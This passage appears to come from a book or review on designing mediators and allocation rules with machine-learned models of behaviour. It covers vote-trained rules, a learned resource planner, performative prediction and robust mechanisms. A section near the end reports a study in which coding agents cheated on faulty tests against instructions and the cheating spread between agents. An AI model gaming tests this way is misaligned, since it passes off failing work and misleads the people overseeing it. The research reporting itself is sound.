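2. *Imitate.* They trained neural networks to predict a player's next contribution from the history of the game. Copies of these networks became virtual players.
3. *Optimise.* Another network learned to divide the fund by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that raise a score. The score was the number of votes it would win from virtual players against a rival rule.
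4. *Test.* New people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to play again. Nobody told them how either rule worked.
5. *Repeat.* The new data improved the virtual players, and the training began again.

To simulate votes, the researchers used a pattern from their pilot studies, in which people mostly voted for the rule that had paid them more relative to the coins they started with. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are a player's total relative payouts under rules $A$ and $B$, the virtual player votes for $A$ with probability

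$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where a larger $s$ makes the vote depend more strictly on payouts. They set $s$ to 1.4 and found that other values led to similar rules.

The learned rule won a majority of votes against every rival.

| Rival | Voters | Share for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
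| Rule trained on "rational" virtual players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The learned rule was a stricter version of the liberal egalitarian one. It also rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to those who gave less than about half. It beat the liberal egalitarian rule by only a few percentage points, and this lead disappeared when inequality was greatest. When the tail players had 2 coins each, the learned rule got 47.4% of the vote, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The liberal egalitarian rule can be stated in one sentence, but nobody would have known how good it was without the procedure that produced the learned rule.

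The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They adjusted payouts less in response to contributions than the learned rule did. They also had much less practice than the network, so the comparison is weak evidence of what an experienced human could do.

The comparison with "rational" virtual players tests whether the human data were worth collecting. These players learned to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. The rule trained on them gave most of the fund to the three tail players, who have a majority of the votes. When real people played under it, the head player soon stopped contributing, and everybody lost. But when all four players started with 10 coins, the two rules did equally well. Human data therefore seem to matter most when people start from unequal positions. However, Tacchetti and colleagues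 describe another rule for this game that was trained entirely on simulated learners, and it also encouraged real people to contribute.

The votes are good evidence of what players wanted. Each of the four votes raised the chance of replaying the chosen rule by 25 percentage points, so nobody could gain by voting against their preference. But a rule that maximises votes can sacrifice a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest changing the score to protect minorities, as laws often do.

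### Starting from a random rule

In the first version of this pipeline, the researchers had to supply sensible rival rules for the network to beat. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) started instead from a rule that divided the fund at random. Each group played two games under the same rule and voted for the one they preferred. The games differed only in how people happened to play them, but over many groups the votes still showed which outcomes people liked. The researchers trained a model to predict these votes from the full record of play, used the model to improve the rule, and collected new data under the improved rule.

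Seven cycles with 1,656 people cost about 40,000 dollars. The final rule was similar to the earlier one and needed about a quarter as many games. It won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a lead that narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. As the rule changed, people changed how they contributed and voted, and models trained on early cycles predicted later ones less well.

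Outside the laboratory, this method can harm people because the system applies rules to them before it has finished learning. A random division might harmlessly lose someone a few coins in an experiment, but in a real dispute it could lose them part of a legal settlement. Balaguer and colleagues suggest limiting the rules that the system may try, or starting with simulated data.

### A learned planner for a shared pool

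*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to a resource that people can use up, with a goal other than winning votes. A pool starts with 200 units. In each round a planner hands out units to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which can never hold more than 200. The game ends if the pool runs out.

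Suppose the planner hands out all 200 units. If the players return 143, the pool refills and they can keep 57 between them every round. Each player would earn more by keeping a larger share, but if they all do, the pool shrinks.

The researchers first tried simple rules that mix equal shares with rewards for returning units. If the pool holds $R$ units and player $i$ returned $c_i$ in the previous round, the player receives

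$$w\,\frac R4+(1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{c_1+c_2+c_3+c_4}.$$

Games with equal shares ($w=1$) usually collapsed quickly, and only 5% lasted all 40 rounds with four active players. Purely proportional shares ($w=0$) kept 60% of games going, but never with all four players. Anyone who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so they then had nothing to return and could never rejoin. An even mix ($w=0.5$) kept all four players active in 30% of games, but they earned little.

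The researchers trained virtual players on 537 games and then trained a planner to maximise the total the players kept. They tested each rule on 40 new groups. Players earned about 150% more under the planner than under the proportional rule, the best of the simple ones. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. The planner kept 65% of games going, and a little over half of those still had all four players. It was only slightly better than the even mix at keeping everyone in, so its main advantage was higher earnings.

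The planner withheld units from people who returned little, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous new offer. It was strict when the pool was low and gave more equal shares when the pool was full. Its network had a memory of the whole game, which made its decisions hard to explain.

So the researchers wrote a simple rule that copied the most important pattern. They kept the formula above but let $w$ depend on the size of the pool:

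$$w=\Big(\frac{R}{200}\Big)^{22}.$$

They chose the exponent by testing many values on the virtual players. A full pool is divided equally. At 190 units, about a third of the pool is divided equally, at 180 about a tenth, and at 150 almost none. People could understand from a few sentences that everyone gets some when there is plenty, and that when there is little, it goes mainly to those who returned the most.

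In a second experiment this formula produced about as much as the planner and shared it more equally. In a third, with 80 groups for each rule, a newly trained planner produced somewhat more than the formula but again shared it less equally. The players rated the formula fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again.

Players therefore preferred the formula to a planner that had accurately learned how people act and earned them more money. Some of this preference may have come from the instructions. Players under the formula read how it worked, while those under the planner read only that it aimed to make everybody as much money as possible. The experiment can't separate a liking for the formula from a liking for a clear explanation.

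The planner's advantage persisted as players gained experience. In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule, even though the instructions for the proportional rule included how much players could keep without shrinking the pool.

All of these players were online recruits from the UK and the US, who played with strangers for small sums in sessions of about half an hour. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) follows this work with larger groups, but its players are simulated. They belong to several overlapping pools and change their behaviour by a fixed formula. Equal shares drove cooperation to almost nothing, and proportional shares held it at about half, with a Gini coefficient of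 0.65. A learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 100%, with a coefficient of about 0.3. The researchers again turned the planner into a simpler rule, which protects players with few connections from running out and stops those with many from accumulating too much. This suggests rules worth testing on people, but a simulation can't show how people would respond to them. A 2025 review by Tacchetti and colleagues describes the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

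### Language models as stand-ins

The virtual players in these studies could play only one game, and the researchers needed hundreds or thousands of human games to train them. General models of human choice may reduce the need for such data. Centaur, published in 2025, is a language model that researchers trained further on people's choices in many psychology experiments. A designer can also ask an ordinary language model to play the part of a participant.

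Such stand-ins sometimes reproduce the direction of a human pattern, as the bidding agents in *Engineering Simplicity* did in ascending and sealed auctions. But *Artificial Institutions* (2026) cites a 2025 study of experimental asset markets in which Thomas Henning and colleagues report that language-model agents "do not replicate human market traders".

Getting the direction right isn't enough to choose between two rules. Suppose a designer tests the double auction on stand-ins that bid exactly what the item is worth to them. The auction appears to create 100 dollars per pair, so the designer prefers it to the posted price, which creates 75. If the real traders are all level 1 players, the auction will create only 50.

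*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports an experiment in which 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Most of them played against the language model GPT-5.2. A chat before play raised cooperation with the model from 49% to 84%. When people could chat, they cooperated with the model at least as often as others did with a human partner.

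But people tended to cooperate with a human partner as long as the partner did, while they tended to cooperate with the model whatever it did. A designer who used language models in place of missing human players and checked only the overall rate of cooperation would miss this difference. Virtual players trained on these data would then be too forgiving, and a rule that relied on people to punish cheating would look weaker than it is.

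Koster and colleagues set a better standard in the common-pool study. They compared real and virtual players on total earnings, inequality, the number of active players and the round in which the pool ran out, and the two groups overlapped closely on all four. Simulations with the virtual players also predicted how well the simple formula would do before anyone had played under it. A designer can apply the same test to a language model, but would need to collect at least some human games.

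### Learning from what people say they want

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help divided groups find common ground. It learns from words and rankings instead of payments. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question, and a language model turns these opinions into several draft statements for the whole group. Another model, trained on people's rankings of earlier drafts, predicts how each member would rank the new ones. A voting rule then combines the predictions to select a draft. The members criticise this draft, and the system revises it.

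The mediator has to learn which statements people will endorse, but it doesn't need to model how they might answer strategically, because it assumes they write what they think.

That assumption is reasonable when a group is only discussing a question, but risky when the statement decides something. Suppose three people rank four drafts, and a mediator gives each draft 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and none for a last. Ann's true order is A, B, C, D. The other two both prefer B, A, C, D. Draft B wins with 8 points to A's 7. If Ann claims her order is A, C, D, B, then B drops to 6 points and A wins. In a system that predicts rankings from written opinions, she could try to get the same effect by describing B as unacceptable.

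Changing the voting system doesn't solve the problem. Tacchetti and colleagues note that every voting system based on rankings is open to strategic behaviour unless it has another serious flaw, such as letting one person decide everything or restricting the options. A restriction is sometimes acceptable, as when a group sets a budget and can still use the median. But most written opinions can't be placed on a single scale as budgets can, so a mediator that learns from them has to rely on people to be sincere.

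## Checking whether learned behaviour will last

A mediator can predict behaviour accurately under one set of rules and still be wrong about behaviour under another. Suppose it has recorded thousands of bids and asks in the midpoint double auction, and the traders are in equilibrium. A buyer with a value of 360 dollars bids 290 and a seller with a cost of 240 asks 310, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 120 dollars. The mediator calculates that if it let pairs trade at the midpoint whenever the bid was at most 100 dollars below the ask, every worthwhile trade in its records would go through. The average gain would apparently rise from 84 dollars to 100.

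But once traders notice the change, buyers can bid less and sellers can ask more without losing the deals they used to make. In the new equilibrium, every bid is 50 dollars lower and every ask is 50 dollars higher. This buyer bids 240 dollars, the seller asks 360, and they still miss the same gain. The same pairs trade at the same prices as before, so the average gain returns to 84 dollars. If the mediator fits its model to the new bids, it will conclude that it should have tolerated a difference of 200 dollars, and later 300.

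### When people adjust to new rules

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) to using large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. He accepted that these models forecast well in the short run. But their equations summarise decisions people made with particular expectations about the future, and a new policy changes those expectations. For example, people spend more of a pay rise they expect to last than of a one-off bonus. A model fitted in years when most changes in income were temporary will therefore underpredict spending after a permanent tax cut.

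Lucas pointed to signs of trouble in the forecasters' habits. They rarely used data from before 1947, although more data should have made their estimates more precise. They kept re-estimating their equations, and when recent errors were all in the same direction, they adjusted the forecast to compensate. If a mediator's model stays accurate only with regular corrections like these, that is also a reason to distrust its predictions about new rules. This criticism also applies to the imitation players in Democratic AI, although the researchers reduced the problem by collecting new data under each new rule.

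In machine learning, the corresponding field is *performative prediction*, which Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced. Let $D(m)$ be the distribution of data that results from using model $m$, and let $R(m,D)$ be the model's average error on data from $D$. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain, there are two natural targets:

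$$m_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_m R\big(m,D(m_{\text{stable}})\big),\qquad m_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_m R\big(m,D(m)\big).$$

A stable model is the best fit to the data people produce in response to it, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. An optimal model has the smallest error once people have reacted to it. An optimal model is usually harder to find, because the designer has to know how people would react to every other model.

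Suppose a mediator publishes an estimate of what a certain kind of claim is worth, and retrains by updating it to match the average of the latest claims. Without an estimate, people would claim 400 dollars on average, and every dollar in the estimate raises the average claim by 50 cents. The mediator publishes 400, sees claims of 600, publishes 600, sees claims of 700, and gradually approaches 800, where the estimate matches the claims and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges to a single stable model if people react weakly enough and the measure of error is well behaved. If claims rose by a dollar or more for every dollar in the estimate, they would never settle. But even the stable estimate of 800 has doubled what people claim, and checking only its accuracy would not reveal this.

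When people react more strongly to predictions, retraining can keep alternating between the same forecasts. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and otherwise crowd onto it. A forecast of 0% causes a jam, so the retrained app forecasts 100%. That empties the road, and the next retraining returns the forecast to 0%. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with this pattern, in which no stable model exists and the best single forecast is 1/2.

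One way to stop the cycle is to alternate between models. If the app forecasts 50% on half of all days and 49% on the rest, the road jams half the time, and no fixed forecast would fit that record noticeably better. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods reaches stability however people react. The methods only need to do about as well, on average over time, as the best fixed model would have done on the same data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for stable mixtures that require few model changes, because each change can take far more resources than collecting data. These methods stop the cycle, but they don't ensure that the participants end up better off.

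### Refusing a good price to get a better one

At a posted price, a trader who will never return does best by answering honestly, so answers at one price help predict answers at others. This changes when the mediator uses a trader's answer to choose that trader's next price.

Suppose a buyer in the running trade comes to the mediator twice, with the same value both times, and meets a new seller each time. The mediator first sets a price of 300. If the buyer accepts, it keeps that price for the second meeting. If the buyer refuses, it concludes that the buyer's value is below 300 and lowers the price to 150. If the buyer answers honestly, these are the best prices for the second meeting and would raise the average gain there from 75 dollars to 84.

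Now consider a buyer with a value of 320. Sellers accept a price of 300 half the time and a price of 150 a quarter of the time. If the buyer says yes at both meetings, the expected gain is

$$2\cdot\tfrac12\cdot(320-300)=20\text{ dollars}.$$

If the buyer refuses the first price and accepts the second, it is

$$\tfrac14\cdot(320-150)=42.50\text{ dollars}.$$

Refusing is better for every buyer with a value between 300 and 350. When they all refuse, the first meeting creates an average gain of about 68 dollars and the second about 82. The total of 150 dollars is exactly what the mediator would have achieved by posting 300 twice and learning nothing.

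The distortion is visible in how often buyers accept. At the first meeting, 42% of returning buyers accept 300, compared with 50% of buyers who come only once. Of the returning buyers who refuse, 57% then accept 150, compared with the 50% who would if their refusals had been honest.

Buyers who care less about the second meeting have less reason to lie. If this buyer has only an even chance of returning, they gain from refusing only when the item is worth less than 330 to them. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin and colleagues, 2013) shows that a seller can learn good prices from a strategic buyer who values goods now more than goods later, but not in general from a perfectly patient one. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) presents a faster method that discourages buyers from refusing prices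 below what the item is worth to them. A seller can do this by delaying price cuts, so that each false refusal makes the buyer miss several good deals.

In a large market, the mediator can avoid the problem by using only other people's answers to set each person's price. This is harder when a few insurers or landlords account for most of the cases, because the mediator has fewer of their peers to learn from and they may coordinate their refusals.

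### Records that cannot show a better rule

Honest answers can still mislead a mediator, because its rules determine what it observes. Suppose it has posted a price of 450 dollars for years, and a quarter of buyers and three quarters of sellers accept. These rates fit the true distributions of buyers' and sellers' values, which are uniform and under which a price of 300 would raise the average gain from 56 dollars to 75. The rates also fit a world in which the buyers who accept value the item at exactly 450 and the rest have no use for it. In that world 450 would be the best price, because a higher price would lose every buyer and a lower one would lose sellers without attracting more buyers. If the mediator kept posting 450, it could believe this forever, and its records would never contradict it.

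In *Stable Mechanisms*, Feng and Liu (2026) turn this into a formal test. They call a mechanism *stable* if it is the designer's best choice under at least one distribution that fits the data the mechanism generates. For a seller who faces a buyer with uniformly distributed values, every posted price can be stable. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since Feng and Liu assume the designer knows the long-run frequency of every message.

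The problem does not show up under the usual revelation principle, because a designer who saw everyone's honest reports would learn the whole distribution. Feng and Liu therefore add a filter between the reports and the designer. With a posted price, the filter shows the designer only whether each value is above or below that price. They prove that an honest direct mechanism with a suitable filter can represent any incentive-compatible mechanism, preserving both its outcomes and what the designer learns from it.

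They then ask which mechanisms remain stable if the designer learns the true distribution over some small set of values. Under mild conditions, the stable posted prices are those at a local peak of revenue. If revenue has a single peak, only the best price is stable. If it has several, a worse price can be stable too. For example, suppose 30% of customers value a product at about 500 dollars and the rest at about 200. A seller who charges 500 earns about 150 dollars per customer, and would earn less after a small price change in either direction. Charging 200 would earn about 200 dollars per customer, but the seller won't discover this without trying a very different price.

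A mediator trying to increase the traders' gains has a harder task than this seller, because it can't infer those gains from acceptances. It has to try some prices far from its usual one.

Feng and Liu's test can also count against cautious rules. In the earlier example, where the mediator did not know whether the market was ordinary or expensive, 450 dollars was the price with the best guarantee. Three quarters of sellers will accept that price in the ordinary market, but only half will in the expensive one. If the market is ordinary, the mediator's own records will soon rule out the expensive market, the possibility that justified the price. A long record of successful predictions under rules that have hardly varied is more worrying, because nothing in it could have exposed a mistake.

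### Litigants and agents with new habits

A mediator can also face people unlike those in its training data because new parties, or new advisers, have arrived. Suppose both sides in a lawsuit expect an award of 50,000 dollars, and a trial would cost each of them 10,000. The plaintiff will accept anything above 40,000 and the defendant will pay anything up to 60,000, so a mediator trained on such cases proposes 50,000. A plaintiff whose chatbot predicts an award of 75,000 will demand at least 65,000, so no settlement suits both sides, although the facts are the same.

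The lawyers in Law360's article complain that clients have inflated expectations, bring inaccurate or irrelevant case law, and second-guess their lawyers more often. A mediator that learned to predict settlements from what lawyers consider reasonable may therefore do worse. One sign would be a rise in refusals among new clients while the mix of cases stays the same.

AI agents that act for people could change the population even faster. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* warned in August 2026 that agents might interact with each other more than people do before anyone knows how to make this go well.

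Madmon and Tennenholtz point out that choosing an agent is itself a strategic decision. In one of their examples, two parties choose agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes bargaining more efficient but also shifts power towards its user. In equilibrium both choose cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. Both would do better using expensive models without the tool, with payoffs of 3.91 and 4.23. If a platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but their total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The first party's payoff rises to 4.62, while the second's falls slightly to 3.85.

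They also apply this idea to measured results from bargaining between 13 language models. Allowing only one company's models, except an outdated one, raises the total payoff in equilibrium by about 11%. If the outdated model stays available, a second equilibrium appears that is worse than having no restriction. Recommending a pair of models, with vouchers for parties who both follow the advice, raises the total by about 30%, and the vouchers cost about a tenth of the original total. These figures assume that people choose their agents in equilibrium, which nobody has tested here. The results still show that a new rule can change which agents take part, so data on the old agents may no longer apply.

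### Textbook mechanisms and language models

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 language models choose in 1,535 high-stakes stories built on simple two-player games. In the basic test, where each model plays against itself, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. In prisoner's dilemmas, the share ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus. A mediator could therefore encounter very different behaviour if many users switched models. Providers withdrew two of the 15 models during the study, before the researchers could repeat their tests.

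The researchers then added five mechanisms from economics and tested them on six models. One of these, the "mediator", was a sentence or two telling each model that a respected independent mediator had privately recommended the cooperative action. It raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, more than contracts, penalties, payments or messages did. This is weaker support for mediation than it appears, because in a prisoner's dilemma the advice doesn't change the incentives and a self-interested player should ignore it. The models seem to have complied because the adviser sounded respectable, and an agent told to get the best deal for its owner might not comply.

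Two of the mechanisms backfired in games of chicken, where each player wants to hold course while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst result for both. Crashes rose from 6% to 38% when the added text told each model that the other had signed a contract to swerve, and to 26% when it described only a message of intent. Holding course is the best reply to someone who will swerve, but both models had received the same assurance.

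Small changes in presentation also affected the results. Stating the payoffs as numbers within the story lowered the share of best outcomes by 10.6 points on average. When the story was removed and only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma were left, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual betrayal, 91% of the time. In games where both players had to pick the same option, shuffling the order of the options lowered the share of best outcomes by 10.5 points. A mediator may therefore change how agents behave by rewording its instructions, even if the rules stay the same.

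Agents can also behave differently around other agents. When Cobben and colleagues combined the choices of different models, the share of best outcomes was 6 points lower than when each model faced itself, and the most cooperative models lost the most. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a more troubling effect in experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade.

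When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat in one experiment, a third of the agents who saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, each of whom saw the work of six neighbours, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It reached only 12% when some honest agents posted warnings. Behaviour also depended on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat.

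All of Vaid's tasks involved programming, so false claims in a negotiation may not spread the same way. But a mediator shouldn't assume an agent that reports honestly when tested alone will still do so after seeing a rival's false report succeed. Keeping reports confidential, as Myerson's mediator does, would remove one way for the habit to spread. If misreports started among agents with a shared history and then appeared among their contacts, that would be a warning sign that the habit was spreading.

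### Participants who learn from experience

What can a mediator promise if it knows only that participants learn from their mistakes? Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, study a designer who faces one participant over many rounds. In each round the designer commits to a policy $p_t$, the participant responds with $r_t$, and both then learn the state of the world $y_t$. Nothing is assumed about how the states arise. The simplest measure of how well the participant learns is *external regret*,

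$$\max_r\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U(r,p_t,y_t)-U(r_t,p_t,y_t)\big],$$

the average amount that the participant could have gained by giving one fixed response every time.

Low regret of this kind isn't enough for a guarantee. A participant with private information could use that information under some policies, ignore it under others, and still do as well as an uninformed person. Camara and colleagues therefore require low *counterfactual internal regret*, which means that the participant must respond nearly as well as possible given any information that their behaviour under other policies would reveal.

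Their running example is a drug company that designs trials to persuade a regulator. A third of the company's drugs are good, and the regulator wants to approve only those. The company's best trial recommends every good drug and half of the bad ones. A recommended drug is then equally likely to be good or bad, so the regulator loses nothing by approving it, and the company gets two thirds of its drugs approved. But a regulator who is still learning could easily refuse. If the trial recommended only 40% of bad drugs, a recommended drug would be good with probability 5/9. Approving it would then be clearly better than refusing, and the company would still get 60% of its drugs approved.

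Camara and colleagues' method builds in a margin of this kind. The designer forecasts the next state from past states, then chooses the policy that works best if the participant's response may fall short of ideal by up to $\varepsilon$. If the participant's regret is $\rho$, then under certain conditions, and apart from forecasting errors, the designer's average shortfall is at most of the order of

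$$\varepsilon+\frac{\rho}{\varepsilon}.$$

A wide margin limits what the designer can achieve, but if the margin is too narrow, the participant's mistakes can hurt the designer. Setting $\varepsilon=\sqrt\rho$ balances these two risks, so that as the participant learns, the designer comes to do as well as in an equilibrium where everyone knew the true frequencies. If the participant may be better informed than the designer, some shortfall from that equilibrium can remain.

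This promise holds only if the true state becomes public after each round. That might happen in insurance disputes in which the repair bill eventually arrives, but not in a trade in which nobody ever learns the other side's value. The policy must also ignore the participant's past responses. The buyer who refused 300 dollars to get a price of 150 shows why. If both prices are treated as fixed, the refusal looks like a mistake that cost 10 dollars, yet it raised the buyer's total gain. So if a policy responds to behaviour, a sensible person may appear to have high regret, and the assumption of low regret no longer describes good play.

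Low regret doesn't protect participants from the designer either. Suppose an item is worth 100 dollars a day to a buyer, who has to order before seeing the day's price and keeps ordering as long as past orders have paid off on average. The seller charges nothing for 50 days, then 200 dollars a day for the next 50. The buyer is 5,000 dollars ahead after day 50, and so keeps ordering until that gain is gone. After 100 days, the buyer has paid 10,000 dollars for items worth 10,000 dollars. The buyer's external regret is zero, because they would have done no better by never ordering. Camara and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues that a seller can extract the full surplus from buyers who use naive learning rules of this type. People who send simple learning agents to a mediator therefore depend on it not to exploit them, and they could check this more easily if the mediator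 published its pricing rule in advance.

### Checking for drift

The easiest check uses data that the mediator may already have. It should set aside all cases under one rule, train its model on the others, and predict what people did under the missing rule. Setting aside random people would test much less, because the model would still have trained on others who faced the same rules. The check is most useful when competing models disagree. In the auction with a tolerance of 100 dollars, a model that copies old bids predicts a bid of 330 from a buyer with a value of 420, while a model of equilibrium predicts 280.

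If past rules have varied too little for this, the mediator can randomise the rules for a small share of cases. Feng and Liu note that Ortner and Chassang proposed small experiments for this purpose in 2018. In the running trade example, setting prices at random in 5% of cases would cost an average of 1.25 dollars per pair. The draw must not depend on people's earlier answers, or people will have a reason to distort those answers. In legal disputes, the parties should agree beforehand to any rule that the draw might select.

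A brief experiment can still mislead, because people need time to adjust. If the mediator quietly introduced the 100-dollar tolerance in a few auctions, traders would bid as usual and the average gain would be 100 dollars. The mediator should announce the new rule to whole groups and keep it in place long enough for traders to adjust. Even then, the groups may not represent everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses predictions that affect both a sample and the wider population. In the worst case, the people in the sample act in ways that make the predictions come true, while the wider population acts in ways that make them false.

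Comparing early with late behaviour shows whether a result lasts, and splitting the comparison by experience and by when people joined can help explain a change. If people on their fifth case behave differently from newcomers in the same month, experience is a likely cause. If this year's newcomers differ from last year's, the population or its advisers may have changed. For AI agents, the mediator can record the model and version where it knows them, and give every new version the same test cases. While it investigates a sudden change, the mediator can fall back on a rule that doesn't rely on its model of the parties' behaviour.

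Finally, the mediator should look for reports that cluster at thresholds. Suppose it pays claims of up to 5,000 dollars without review. If most 100-dollar bands contain about 100 claims, but the band just below 5,000 contains 400 and those just above it are nearly empty, people are probably adjusting their claims to avoid review. Round numbers attract honest claims too, so the mediator could move the threshold to 4,700 for a random group and see whether the cluster moves too. Honest claimants would have no reason to change their claims.

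## Combining a guarantee with learned predictions

A model of behaviour can pass every available test and still be wrong about the next case. A mediator can still benefit from the model without fully trusting it. It can use the model only to choose among rules that are already safe, limit how far a wrong prediction can change the outcome, or start with large precautions and relax them as data arrive.

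### Choosing by best guess among the safest rules

In *Robust Procurement*, Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2025) describe a designer who first keeps only the rules with the highest guarantee, then picks the one that the designer's model predicts will do best on average. The method is meant for a designer who needs approval from someone who has the same goal but less faith in the model. Oil and gas contracts, for example, have to remain viable under conservative price assumptions. The same two steps also suit a designer who distrusts their own model.

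Suppose a town buys road salt from a single supplier. The $q$th tonne is worth $100-q$ dollars to the town. The supplier's cost per tonne, $\theta$, is between 20 and 50 dollars, and only the supplier knows it. The town's best guess is that every cost in this range is equally likely.

The town can guarantee itself 1,250 dollars by offering 2,500 dollars for 50 tonnes, which every supplier will accept. No rule guarantees more, because trade with a supplier whose cost is 50 can't create more than 1,250 dollars in total.

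If the town trusted its guess completely, it would use a rule that David Baron and Roger Myerson found in 1982. The more the town buys from expensive suppliers, the more it has to pay cheap ones to stop them from claiming to be expensive. The rule accounts for this by adding $F(\theta)/f(\theta)$ to the effective cost of each tonne, where $F(\theta)$ is the share of suppliers with costs up to $\theta$ and $f(\theta)$ is the density. With the uniform guess, the addition is $\theta-20$, so the town buys $120-2\theta$ tonnes. It gains 1,400 dollars on average if the guess is right. But it buys only 20 tonnes from a supplier with a cost of 50, and if all suppliers turn out to have that cost, it gains only 800 dollars.

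The two-step rule adds a floor to these quantities:

$$q^*(\theta)=\max\{120-2\theta,\ 50\}.$$

The town can offer this as a menu. It pays 2,500 dollars for the first 50 tonnes, then buys up to 30 more at prices that fall from 35 dollars a tonne to 20. Suppliers with costs above 35 dollars a tonne sell only the first 50 tonnes, while a supplier with a cost of 20 sells all 80.

| Rule | Average if the guess is right | Guarantee |
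|---|---|---|
| 50 tonnes for 2,500 dollars | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Quantities with a floor | 1,325 | 1,250 |
| Best guess alone | 1,400 | 800 |

With the floor, the town gets half of what its guess could add and keeps the same guarantee. The only reason to buy little from expensive suppliers is to pay cheap ones less, so doing this is wasteful if expensive suppliers are common.

A floor may not be enough if the town could also be wrong about the value of the salt and can't change its order later. If each tonne might be worth up to 10 dollars less than expected, the highest guarantee is 800 dollars, and a floor of 40 tonnes still gives the best rule. If the difference might be up to 20 dollars, the highest guarantee is 450 dollars, but a menu with the corresponding floor of 30 tonnes could leave the town with only 75 dollars, because it might buy 80 tonnes from a cheap supplier and find that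 they were worth much less than expected. Mishra and colleagues show that the best rule then buys less from suppliers with intermediate costs, which also reduces what the town must pay the cheapest ones.

This method puts the guarantee first, which can reduce the expected gain. In the earlier example with an ordinary and an expensive market, only a price of 450 dollars had the highest guarantee, so the mediator's best guess could not affect the choice. Mishra and colleagues therefore also consider a longer list of all rules whose guarantee is at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the highest. With $\gamma=0.9$, the mediator would post a price of about 403 dollars. The guarantee would fall by less than 2 dollars per pair, and the expected gain would rise from 48.75 to 56.36. With $\gamma=0.75$, the price would be 375 and the expected gain 59.06. A mediator that is fairly confident in its guess should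 probably use a longer list.

### Limiting the effect of a wrong prediction

Computer scientists use two numbers to judge a rule that relies on predictions. *Consistency* measures how well the rule does when the prediction is right, and *prediction robustness* measures how well it does when the prediction is arbitrarily wrong. *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design* (Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues, 2022) applies both to the choice of a meeting place.

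Each person reports a preferred location on a map and wants the meeting to be as close to it as possible. The mediator tries to keep the average distance short. The standard strategy-proof rule takes the medians of the east–west and north–south positions separately. The average distance is then at most $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, times the smallest possible.

Suppose the mediator has a prediction of the best place. It adds copies of this prediction to the reports, as if extra people had asked for that place, and takes the medians as before. With $n$ people it adds $cn$ copies, where $c$, between 0 and 1, expresses the mediator's confidence in the prediction.

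For example, suppose five people are 0, 1, 2, 6 and 9 kilometres east of a town hall, so the median is 2. If the mediator predicts 5 and adds two copies of that prediction to the list, the median moves to 5. If it absurdly predicts 100, two copies move the median only to 6. Four copies would move it to 9, where the easternmost person is.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the average distance, as a multiple of the smallest possible, is at most

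$$\frac{\sqrt{2c^2+2}}{1+c}\ \text{(prediction right)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sqrt{2c^2+2}}{1-c}\ \text{(prediction arbitrarily wrong)}.$$

| Confidence $c$ | Copies for five people | Prediction right | Prediction arbitrarily wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.09 | 2.54 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.01 | 9.06 |

Most of the benefit comes from moderate confidence. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 saves at most 8% of the smallest possible distance when the prediction is right, but more than triples the limit when the prediction is wrong. No other strategy-proof rule that treats everyone alike and doesn't use chance offers a better trade-off.

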